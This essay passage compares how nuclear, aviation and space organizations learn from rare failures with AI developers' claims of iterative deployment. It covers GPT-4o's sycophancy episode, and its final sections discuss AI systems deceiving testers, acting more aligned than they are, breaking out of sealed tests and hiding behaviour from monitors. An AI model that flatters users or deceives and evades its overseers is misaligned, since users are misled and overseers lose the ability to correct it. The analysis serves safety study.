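The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Accident Sequence Precursor program starts from reports that plants must send the NRC, generally within 60 days, when certain things go wrong. Analysts screen these for events that removed at least one safeguard against damage to the reactor's core. They then take a risk model of the plant, mark as failed whatever failed in the event, and leave everything else at its normal failure rate. The model gives the probability that the event would have ended in core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor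 if it is at least one in 1,000. If equipment was broken for weeks but not needed during that time, analysts calculate how much that period added to the risk.

Some invented numbers for an event like the one at Davis-Besse show why this is useful. The valve has stuck open, so the analyst sets its failure probability to 1. Suppose the emergency pumps have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and operators have a one in 50 chance of wrongly turning them off for too long. The probability of core damage is then about 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021. Misled operators account for about 95 percent of it, so better training or a clearer gauge would reduce the risk far more than better pumps. A manager who saw only a faulty valve would probably just have replaced it.

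The programme's first report, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and ranked the 1977 event at Davis-Besse among the most serious. The operators' own institute objected that the report's estimate of the industry's overall rate of severe core damage was far too high. Both sides used the same events, so they disagreed mostly about the probabilities of the further steps to core damage that had not happened.

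### Operators who inspect one another

The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The companies also had a commercial motive, because another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees later described them as hostages of each other.

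INPO collects event reports from its members, looks for events with lessons for other plants, and sends out recommendations. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends weeks at each site, watches people work, and checks whether the plant has carried out earlier recommendations. If INPO had existed in 1977, Kelly's warning could have gone to every similar plant, and a visiting team could later have asked operators what they would do if the gauge rose while the pressure fell.

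INPO cannot close a plant, but it can apply pressure by rating plants and criticizing their management. Chief executives see how their plants' ratings compare with others, and the companies' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticized the owner's management so severely that its top executives soon left.

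The ratings and evaluations are confidential, which encourages plants to be frank with inspectors but prevents outsiders from checking how well INPO does its job. The published literature is mostly descriptive. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011), in *The gift of failure*, credit INPO and its international counterpart with a major role in spreading lessons, setting standards and helping plants assess themselves, but do not estimate how many accidents this prevented.

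### Davis-Besse again, 2002

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole in it about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to withstand the reactor's full pressure, still held the water in.

Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier refuelling shutdowns but had not removed all of them. When rust particles kept clogging the radiation monitors' filters, staff changed the filters more often. Like NASA's engineers with the O-rings, they had got used to signs that should have worried them.

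This time the warning from other plants had arrived. French engineers had found a leaking nozzle at the Bugey plant in 1991. Early in 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles, which are more dangerous because they can cause a nozzle to break off. In August the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced the decision.

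The NRC's precursor analysts eventually estimated that the plant's condition had created about a six in 1,000 chance of core damage, which made it a significant precursor. The estimate came too late to affect the decision because the programme calculates a problem's risk only after people have found it.

Unlike the plants in 1977, FirstEnergy and the regulator both had the relevant information in 2001, yet they agreed to keep the reactor running for another few weeks. In the institutions' defense, the inspection happened sooner than FirstEnergy had wanted and found the hole before the lining burst.

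### What the outcome studies found

*Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews a large body of research on learning from failure. Dahlin and colleagues report that accidents at railway, mining and airline companies have tended to make later accidents less likely. They sort the studies by what an organization needs in order to learn. Opportunity is enough information about what went wrong and enough time to think about it. Motivation is the willingness to spend attention and money on the problem, and ability is the skill to find the cause and change what people do.

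The best-known evidence on opportunity comes from rocket launches. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Using a regression, they found that an organization's past failures lowered the odds that its next launch would fail, but they found little sign that its past successes did.

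They also estimated that organizations kept 89 percent of what they had learned from failures after one year, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, 56 percent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, and less than half a percent of the knowledge from a success. These figures come from a statistical model of how strongly old launches predict new ones, and nobody tested what the engineers remembered.

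Organizations may learn more from failures than from successes because failures get investigated. NASA did little about the foam that dented a booster on an *Atlantis* flight in October 2002, but after the loss of *Columbia* investigators interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai attributes the difference to NASA having counted the *Atlantis* flight as a success. However, launch programmes that kept going after failures may have been the ones with enough money and political support to investigate properly, so money may explain some of their improvement.

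*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) used the accidents and incidents of American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997 to study which failures airlines learn the most from. It counted an airline as learning if, controlling for other influences, its rate of these events later fell. Airlines whose past events had a wide variety of causes improved more than airlines whose events had similar causes.

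An airline executive described two accidents at his airline. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft and had an accident. Within a year, mechanics forgot to replace some engine covers after repairing another aircraft, and both its engines lost oil in flight. An airline that looked at either accident alone could have blamed the person involved. Investigators who looked at the two together noticed that everyone had been in a hurry, because the airline had made on-time departure a key goal.

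The benefit of varied causes applied mainly to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines, which are more complex, learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organizations struggle to use complex information.

Near-misses gave a more mixed result. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, near-misses here were again events that luck had kept from being worse. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. This fits the laboratory finding that people take a near-miss more seriously when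 they can see how close it came to disaster. It also suggests that airlines were least likely to learn from the events they most needed an outside analyst to interpret.

Publicity affects motivation, but not always in the same direction. Dahlin and colleagues describe two studies by Desai. In one, railway companies invested more in their tracks after accidents that got more press coverage. In the other, press coverage of near-misses involving air traffic controllers reduced learning from those events. This may be because the controllers thought they had done well by preventing a collision, while the newspapers treated the same events as scandals.

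Motivation also fades. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), as summarized by Dahlin and colleagues, studied drug companies that had to recall a product. A recent recall led a company to work at preventing the next one. As time passed, its attention returned to profits and other goals, and the benefit shrank. Dahlin and colleagues conclude that a company can lose these gains unless it builds them into equipment or routine.

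Marcus and Nichols examined ability more closely by comparing two American nuclear plants. The plants had the same type of reactor and had opened at about the same time, but one was among the best in the country and the other among the most troubled. The researchers disguised the plants' names, interviewed 24 managers and engineers in 1992 and 1994, and had people at each plant check the resulting histories.

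The good plant kept a history of every piece of equipment and inspected its major components every five years. It did extra inspections even when a manufacturer said they were unnecessary. After a problem, it formed a team from several departments, and up to 100 people had to read the team's report. Part of managers' pay depended on whether persistent problems got solved. The troubled plant hired one set of consultants after another but rarely finished what they started. When a reactor there suffered severe damage, earlier studies had identified the mistake an operator might make, and the plant had promised to act on them but hadn't followed through.

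Both companies then cut their plants' budgets, by as much as 4 percent at the good plant. Its engineers doubted they could stay as watchful as before, and the plant began to resemble the troubled one. Some experienced staff were leaving, and in one event several people noticed a problem but those in charge did not acknowledge it.

Two plants can't establish a general rule, and the good plant's equipment was ageing at the same time. But there is some statistical support in data on 74 plants from 1980 to 1985, where poor profits in one period were associated with more significant events in the next. Marcus and Nichols warn that this analysis used many variables for a small number of plants.

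### Seven conditions for learning

Together, the institutions and studies suggest which conditions an organization needs in order to learn from rare events, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

1. Somebody detects and records the event. The FAA's first programme had nothing to analyse because nobody sent it anything. NORAD kept no record before June 1980 of how often its computers produced false data, so no one could tell whether its repairs worked. Voluntary reports are enough to reveal a hazard, but measuring its frequency takes something closer to the NRC's compulsory reports.

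2. The people who report are protected. Reports to the FAA went from none in six months to about 400 a month once NASA received them and the immunity was strong. The change of recipient and the stronger immunity came together, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. Protection also has a cost. After one event, the NRC pressed the good plant in the study by Marcus and Nichols for more control over its staff, and the plant resisted harsh discipline because it depended on those same people to bring problems forward.

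3. Someone independent of production investigates. An investigator who answers to the manager of a plant has reason to prefer a cheap explanation, usually an operator's mistake. Dahlin and colleagues cite Perrow's finding that operators took the blame for 70 to 80 percent of industrial accidents, while a re-examination put their share at 30 to 40 percent. The good nuclear plant did well with teams of its own staff, though, and INPO depends on the industry it inspects. Distance from the particular schedule and budget at stake may therefore matter more than complete independence from the industry.

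4. Lessons cross company lines. TWA's crew did not know about United's near-miss, and Three Mile Island's operators had not learned the lesson of Davis-Besse. Sharing information is only part of the job. Haunschild and Sullivan note that British Airways had recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and that investigators of the 2000 Concorde crash found that Air France had not made them. INPO's visits are a partial answer, because somebody comes back to check.

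5. Authority to stop is settled in advance. An American nuclear plant's licence says how long it may run with a given safety system out of action. If one of two sets of emergency pumps breaks, for instance, operators typically have three days to repair it or start shutting down. At Davis-Besse the licence also forbade running with a known leak through the wall of the reactor vessel, but in 2001 the leak was only probable, and the rule did not cover that. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down in such a case. The argument for this condition rests on cases like this one and on *Challenger*, where managers repeatedly waived a formal constraint on launching. None of the outcome studies tested it.

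6. The fix addresses the class of event. After Three Mile Island, the NRC made plants install indicators that showed whether a relief valve was really open. It also had them rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could protect the core before they knew what had gone wrong. Those procedures help with leaks that have nothing to do with a relief valve. The airline results support looking for shared causes, but they do not show which fixes work. Carroll and Fahlbruch quote a colleague's "killer question": "How do we know our countermeasures are the right ones?"

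7. The lesson is kept. The launch and drug-recall studies both found that experience loses its effect with time, and they measured this directly, so the evidence here is comparatively good. People carry some of the knowledge themselves. Of the first six people hired at the good nuclear plant, five were still there when Marcus and Nichols visited, and its troubles grew as the older staff became harder to replace. A new valve indicator stays in place when its designer retires, but a rule survives only if someone keeps enforcing it.

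Meeting some of these conditions does not make up for missing others. In 2001, the events at other plants were on record and the warning had passed between companies, but nobody had decided what would force Davis-Besse to shut down.

### Many similar events and slow change

These industries also had advantages that no reporting system can supply, including a large number of similar events. Fatal airline accidents were already rare in the 1990s, at about one in three million flights, but the nine largest American airlines still averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. The reporting system now receives more than 100,000 reports a year. Even in the launch study, failures were not very rare, at about one launch in eleven, so its findings may not apply to an organization that has never had a serious failure and is trying to avoid its first.

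Organizations can also fail to learn from frequent events. Dahlin and colleagues compare American transport with hospitals. Over about 25 years, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half and the risk of a train accident by 70 percent, while hospitals made little or no progress against fatal errors. Hospitals have far more errors to learn from than railways do. But while a derailment makes it obvious that something was wrong, a patient may die after perfect surgery or recover after a mistake, so staff can learn little from the outcome about whether they did the right thing.

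The other advantage is that the technology changes slowly. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, and pilots at many companies use the same airports and procedures. American nuclear plants rely on two basic kinds of reactor, most of them built before 1990. A fix to the relief valve at one plant therefore made sense at others and still made sense ten years later. This also helped analysts estimate risk, since a pump's past failure rate was a fair guide to its rate the next year.

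Even a small change could make old experience less reliable. The good nuclear plant installed instruments that automated a task operators had done by hand. This was meant to reduce dependence on the operators' performance, but Marcus and Nichols report that it also allowed overconfidence, and in this setting the people in charge did not acknowledge the problem that others had seen. Their long experience with the manual method could not have prepared them for a mistake that the new equipment made possible. An organization that replaces most of its technology every few months would face this problem each time, and would have to test whether its old fixes still worked before relying on them.

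## What do AI developers claim to learn from deployment, and when would the claim hold?

Frontier developers do replace their technology that often. OpenAI put the model GPT-4o into its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to it over the next year. Yet the company argues that releasing systems in quick succession improves safety, because its staff learn things from real users that no laboratory test would show, and because small steps leave time to correct a mistake before the next system arrives.

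### What the companies say

OpenAI's case began with GPT-3, a model that continues or answers the text it is given. From June 2020 the company let outside developers use GPT-3 through an API, which passed their requests to the model on OpenAI's own computers. Staff could therefore see how people used the model, limit how much they used it and stop those who abused it.

OpenAI reported what it learned from deploying GPT-3 in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Staff had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but many of the hundreds of people and groups they stopped from misusing GPT-3 wanted something else, such as spam for dubious medical products or role-play of racist fantasies. Staff had also capped the length of GPT-3's answers, because past propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. In a pilot study, the cap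 made little difference to how often customers broke the rules. Staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk, because they can make a misleading article look popular.

Some of these lessons reached later models. The standard academic tests didn't match the abuse OpenAI's staff were seeing, so they built their own programs to detect material such as hate speech and harassment and used them to filter training data. OpenAI admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively than it might have, because it had considered GPT-3 an internal research project. The new filtering comes close to organizational learning, since it outlasted the model that prompted it.

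By 2025 OpenAI had changed its view of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would arrive. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect a sudden jump, which developers could only practise for. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so that developers could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, releasing a system helps safety, and holding it back means losing what developers would have learned from it. OpenAI was still writing about its experience in July 2026, when it published a post on models that run for long periods.

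OpenAI also wrote in the 2025 statement that insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It foresaw models too risky for ordinary release, which it might test in secure settings, offer only to trusted users or keep in-house while releasing tools they had helped make. OpenAI did not say there what evidence would lead it to withhold a model.

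Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, took a gloomier view. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and that the company was not confident this would go well. Anthropic favoured experimental research and wanted a range of projects to cover both the possibility that safety would be easy and the possibility that it would be extremely difficult.

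The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk a "living document" that the company will update as it learns about AI's abilities and dangers. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision could mean that the company is learning, or that it is moving the standard to fit what it wants to release, as NASA did when it accepted more and more damage to the O-rings. To tell which, an outsider would have to check whether each change followed new evidence and whether it made release harder or easier.

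Google DeepMind's researchers are the most explicit about what the argument assumes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) relies on "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability won't jump sharply as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If that holds, developers can test their safety methods on each model to find the assumptions that fail as models improve, and they need to plan only a few steps ahead.

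But Shah and colleagues exclude harms large enough to significantly damage humanity from this trial and error, because developers "cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". Developers have to prepare before they have clear evidence that a model can do such harm, which Shah and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accordingly identifies dangerous levels of ability in advance. In April 2026 the company added lower levels to help it notice less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The American nuclear regulator similarly records events with a one in a million chance of core damage and does not wait for those with a one in 1,000 chance.

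### Misuse, adaptation and alignment

The developers' texts combine three claims, and the evidence for one may say little about the others.

The best-supported claim is that deployment reveals misuse. OpenAI's staff did not predict what many abusers would do with GPT-3, and watching real use corrected their mistaken expectations within two years. The method works for spam because there are many spammers and each does limited harm. It would work much less well against someone who needs a model's help only once, for example to make a biological weapon, because the first success could be a disaster. Staff can also miss abuse they are not looking for, and in 2022 OpenAI wondered what kinds of incident it was still failing to detect.

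The developers also claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt. Schools can change their exams, and companies can repair software before stronger models find the flaws. This adaptation does not require the developer to learn anything, but it does require enough time between systems. OpenAI expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and thought that the world afterwards would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. People had five centuries to adapt to those earlier changes. The claim also has little measurement behind it. In 2022 OpenAI knew of local effects on jobs such as copywriting but lacked a good understanding of the net effect.

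The developers say that mistakes in the current system teach them how to align the next one, that is, how to make it behave in line with people's values, instructions and intentions. Of their claims, this one matters most for later systems. It can be true only if people can see the failures and recover from them, and if the next system resembles the current one.

Some failures are hard to notice even when they happen in front of people. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, but which survive human scrutiny. A developer reading thousands of these conversations would count them as successes. Recovery means that the harm is small enough to survive and that somebody can stop it. A company can withdraw a model from its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or undo a payment that an AI agent has made to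 a thief.

The developers' continuity premise is meant to ensure that the next system resembles the current one. Without that resemblance, a safeguard's good record may be no guide to how it will perform on the next system, as the worked example with two unknowns showed. Continuity of general ability is not enough for the argument. The behaviour of a particular safeguard or training method has to carry over, and this can change abruptly while a model's average test scores rise smoothly.

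Suppose, as an invented example, that developers run each new model 10,000 times in a sealed test environment, and that the chance of a break-out in any one run is one in a million for the first generation, one in 100,000 for the second and one in 10,000 for the third. The expected number of break-outs is then 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The risk grows tenfold each generation, but the developers would most likely see no break-outs in the first two generations, then have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one in the third. A smooth trend therefore doesn't guarantee an early warning, but it does make it likelier that the first break-out comes from a model only somewhat stronger than its predecessor, which is easier to contain than one that is much stronger.

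### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI made a public mistake and corrected it within days. The episode is a good test of the developers' claim because the fault was in the model's behaviour and came from how OpenAI had trained it.

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

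The result was a sycophantic model, whose responses catered to people even when this did them no good. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the model change over time.

The tests before release did not catch this. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the good results over the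 testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch also had a well-founded worry and too little data to persuade their managers, although their warning was far more definite.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was in use for about five days. The company published a short explanation that week and a detailed one on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the short one "relatively thin" and compared the detailed one to a good report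 on a service outage.

Restoring the old model was a local fix. OpenAI promised wider changes as well:

- Problems of behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could block a release even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some users could volunteer to try a model early.
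- The company would explain the known limitations of small updates too.

OpenAI also learned, without looking for it, how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. These changes address a class of event, and the rule about blocking releases doesn't require anyone to foresee the next fault exactly. But they were promises, and OpenAI will show whether the lesson lasted only when testers again feel uneasy about a model with excellent metrics and a release date, and their managers have to decide whether to release it.

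The fault was easy to correct because it was common, visible and reversible. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a problem that affected one user in a million each week would reach about 500 people, and the flattery affected far more. People could recognize flattery in their own conversations and remember how the model had answered a week earlier. OpenAI had kept the previous version and ran both on its own computers, so it could switch back, although it could not take back advice that somebody had already acted on.

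The case gives less reason to trust user feedback. Users' thumbs-up ratings had probably helped cause the problem, and the trial users liked the model that OpenAI later withdrew. If the new version had been only slightly more flattering than the old one, users might still have rated it well and nobody would have complained.

### When trial and error breaks down

Three years before the GPT-4o update, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) how this kind of feedback could mislead. He accepts that people solve most technical problems by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He argues that if alignment can be solved that way, humanity will probably survive, so efforts to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where the method fails.

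Two such cases were already familiar. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, or an AI might behave well to deceive the people watching it. Wentworth thinks simpler failures are more likely. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from sending the messages, so the dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before.

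Wentworth sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training removes the faults people notice and favours those they regularly overlook. The GPT-4o update partly fits his argument, since training on approval did reward the wrong thing. But it went better than his argument would predict, because the flattery became so strong that people noticed it. His argument is about the faults that remain after the obvious ones are gone, and a quick rollback can't show how many of those there are.

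Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Wentworth imagines a person asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and its owner never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. No laboratory test revealed the damage it did to people. Deployment eventually did, but only after decades of large-scale use had harmed them. A chatbot that slowly made people more dependent on it could go undetected in the same way, since two days of monitoring early use would be far too short.

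Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't tell from Bob's vote whether he chose well. Trial and error will improve the campaigner's methods much faster than the friend's.

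Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since organizations hide problems from themselves all the time and civilization has survived. He replies that wiping out humanity was difficult with twentieth-century technology. The reply is reasonable, but his conclusion then depends on how much more dangerous AI will be, which his examples don't establish.

Another reply is that trial and error works better in some fields than in others, because some get quicker and clearer feedback. Researchers can often get better feedback on a problem by changing how they study it. For instance, one team could train a hidden fault into a model and see whether another team finds it. Both teams could then safely repeat a task that might allow only one attempt in real life.

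The reply is more convincing about finding faults than about building very powerful systems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) explores whether developers could start with a fairly capable AI that is more or less under control and improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible, meaning it would reliably let people correct it. The essay treats this as an open possibility, but describes trying to build a corrigible superintelligence as reckless and likely to fail. Even readers sympathetic to the case for iteration may therefore doubt that it extends to the most powerful systems.

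### One critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. But he argues that they will at some point run a system able to kill everyone, and that if it is misaligned they won't get to correct the mistake. People usually solve hard problems by making many attempts. In his view, developers must instead get everything important right on the "first critical try", without knowing beforehand exactly what is important.

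Earlier experience could still help if the dangerous system's problems appeared in its safer predecessors. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that they would. A more intelligent system has new options, so a problem may first appear at a high level of ability, or may return because an earlier patch suppressed it only at lower levels.

He is most concerned about deception. Suppose AI systems, at some level of ability, begin to act more aligned than they are to fool their developers. If nobody knows when this will happen relative to other alignment problems, a neutral guess is that about half of those problems will first appear after it. Developers would then be looking for new faults in systems that try to hide them. Because the guess of one half only expresses ignorance, the argument shows that many problems could come too late, but not how many will.

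Developers could try to produce such problems early, in a laboratory. According to MIRI, they would have to predict all the later problems, or a list that includes them all, then create them in weaker systems and find solutions that still work on the stronger ones. Google DeepMind's approach depends on the same steps for severe harms, which is why its researchers stress that they need to look only a few scales ahead.

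In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures. Researchers can already study toy versions of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding a model's internals, though they can't yet meet them. He also rejects the idea that a system would conceal its abilities until it could strike, because training constantly rewards impressive results and would weed out any AI that held back. He therefore expects developers to see a model that can do something slightly less terrible before they see one that can do something terrible.

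Christiano's answer on deception is that researchers can study the problem of an AI that acts more aligned than it is before such an AI becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, the outcome is disastrous whatever other problems deception hides. If they solve it, they can observe those problems and work on them too. The hidden problems therefore add little to the overall danger beyond the difficulty of solving deception itself.

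This is a good answer to the claim that late problems are unobservable. It is a weaker answer to the worry about time, because developers would still need to solve the problems they found before somebody built a dangerous system. Shah and colleagues don't assume they will have much time. Their assumption of continuity is relative to computing power and research effort, not calendar time. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, several generations could pass in the time it now takes developers to understand one. OpenAI needed three days to recognize an obvious fault in GPT-4o and another five to publish a full explanation. Shah and colleagues expect to hand more of the safety work to AI, so they would also need to know whether those systems can be trusted.

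Engineers in most fields have to fix faults because their products fail until they do. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI may be different. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it until too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one less. OpenAI's experience in 2022 is consistent with that. Developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3, so safety research helped commercially. But OpenAI warned that safety and commercial success would not always coincide, since a user and society may want different things. Customers will complain about a model that ignores their instructions, but they have less reason to complain about one that follows them at someone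 else's expense.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage was the first-named author of OpenAI's 2022 lessons and later led its policy research. After leaving, he objected to how the company used the GPT-2 episode. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It feared misuse, so it withheld the full model and gave a few news outlets access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the fears exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model.

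The 2025 statement presented this approach as suited to a world where AGI arrives suddenly, in which developers treat today's systems with "outsized caution". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a stronger version, in which the caution is "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI seems to have changed the wording soon after publication. Both versions imply that the company had been more careful with GPT-2 than was warranted.

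Brundage replied that the release of GPT-2 had been iterative deployment. He recalled that OpenAI had released the model in increments, shared lessons at each step and received thanks from many security experts (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said none of this depended on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He worried that under the new account, people who wanted caution would have to provide overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that otherwise the company would "just keep shipping".

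Suppose that in 2019 OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse of GPT-2 at 5 percent. If that estimate was right, nothing would go wrong 19 times out of 20, so a cautious person should have expected the harmless outcome. That outcome is therefore weak evidence about whether a few months' delay was excessive. Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments judged a reckless manager by how his mission ended. Anyone who now calls the caution over GPT-2 excessive because nothing happened makes the same error about a cautious decision.

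OpenAI could answer that unnecessary caution also has drawbacks, because a company that delays every model over a 5 percent worry will learn slowly. This is true, but the staged release of GPT-2 shows how to reduce that problem. Staff could watch for abuse of the small version while they could still withhold the large one, an option a developer loses once people can download a model.

The disagreement also concerns how similar successive systems are. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems very often with minor changes between them. He said some of OpenAI's systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed before. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, added that gradual release may expose the public to harmful abilities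 before developers have dealt with them. The GPT-4o episode partly supports both views, since the update was supposed to be subtle and OpenAI concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

### How AI developers differ from the nuclear commands

AI developers see far more events than Harold Brown and NORAD's generals did. NORAD had dozens of possible threats to evaluate in 1979, whereas OpenAI can draw on the conversations of hundreds of millions of people every week. Most of these events are mild, and counting them helps to predict a grave failure only if the mild events and the grave failure have a common cause, as the injury figures at Texas City showed.

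Developers can also repeat an event, which NORAD's investigators could not do with the false alarm of November 1979. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, its developer can run the same conversation through the same model a thousand times, count how often the answer recurs, change one sentence and try again. The developer can then include these tests in the checks on every later model, as OpenAI planned to do for sycophancy. March and colleagues recommended simulation to organizations with little experience, and here developers can run the simulation on the real system. Repeating an event is less exact when an AI agent acts on live websites or alongside other agents, because those will have changed by the time of the test.

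AI companies can also publish their failures more easily. OpenAI publicly explained the GPT-4o failure a week after it finished releasing the update, and competitors could read the explanation, whereas secrecy had hidden the false warnings of 1962 from outsiders. But a company chooses what to publish, and flattery that every user could see was hard to hide. A company could more easily stay silent about a fault that only its staff had noticed, and its executives would have some of the same reasons to do so as Sagan's officers, such as embarrassment and fear for their budgets.

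The nuclear commands had a great advantage in that their equipment changed slowly. NORAD's old computers were themselves a danger, but a lesson about them stayed useful for a decade. AI developers can fix things much faster, but their systems also change faster, so each fix goes out of date sooner. In 2025, OpenAI was already describing a "new paradigm" of models that reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and it wanted to learn how to make them safe by observing their real-world use. Lessons from GPT-3 about spam still applied to those models, but lessons about how a model reaches its answers might not.

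The Soviet Union pressed American commanders to keep their forces ready, but they had no commercial rivals, as AI companies do. The companies acknowledge in their own publications that this competition can endanger safety. Shah and colleagues want common standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a race without time for adequate precautions, and in 2022 it conceded that more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and align, which can mean giving up immediate profit.

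Some evidence suggests that this pressure has affected decisions. Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2022 lessons, helped lead OpenAI's team on long-term risks until he resigned in 2024. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Nolan reports, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the company never gave it the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment. These are accounts from one side of a dispute, and they can't show how much safer a slower company would have been. They do suggest that the conflict between production and safety is at least as strong in AI companies as it was at NASA.

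The last difference, which has no counterpart in the nuclear record, is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Engineers could not make NORAD's suspect chip fail again, but the chip had no way to detect a test. A capable AI system may be able to detect one, and might then behave better for its testers than for its users. OpenAI lists a model deceiving its operator among the harms that developers should act on early. Shah and colleagues propose treating an AI as an untrusted insider, someone with access who might be working against the organization. They also warn against using a monitor's reports to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

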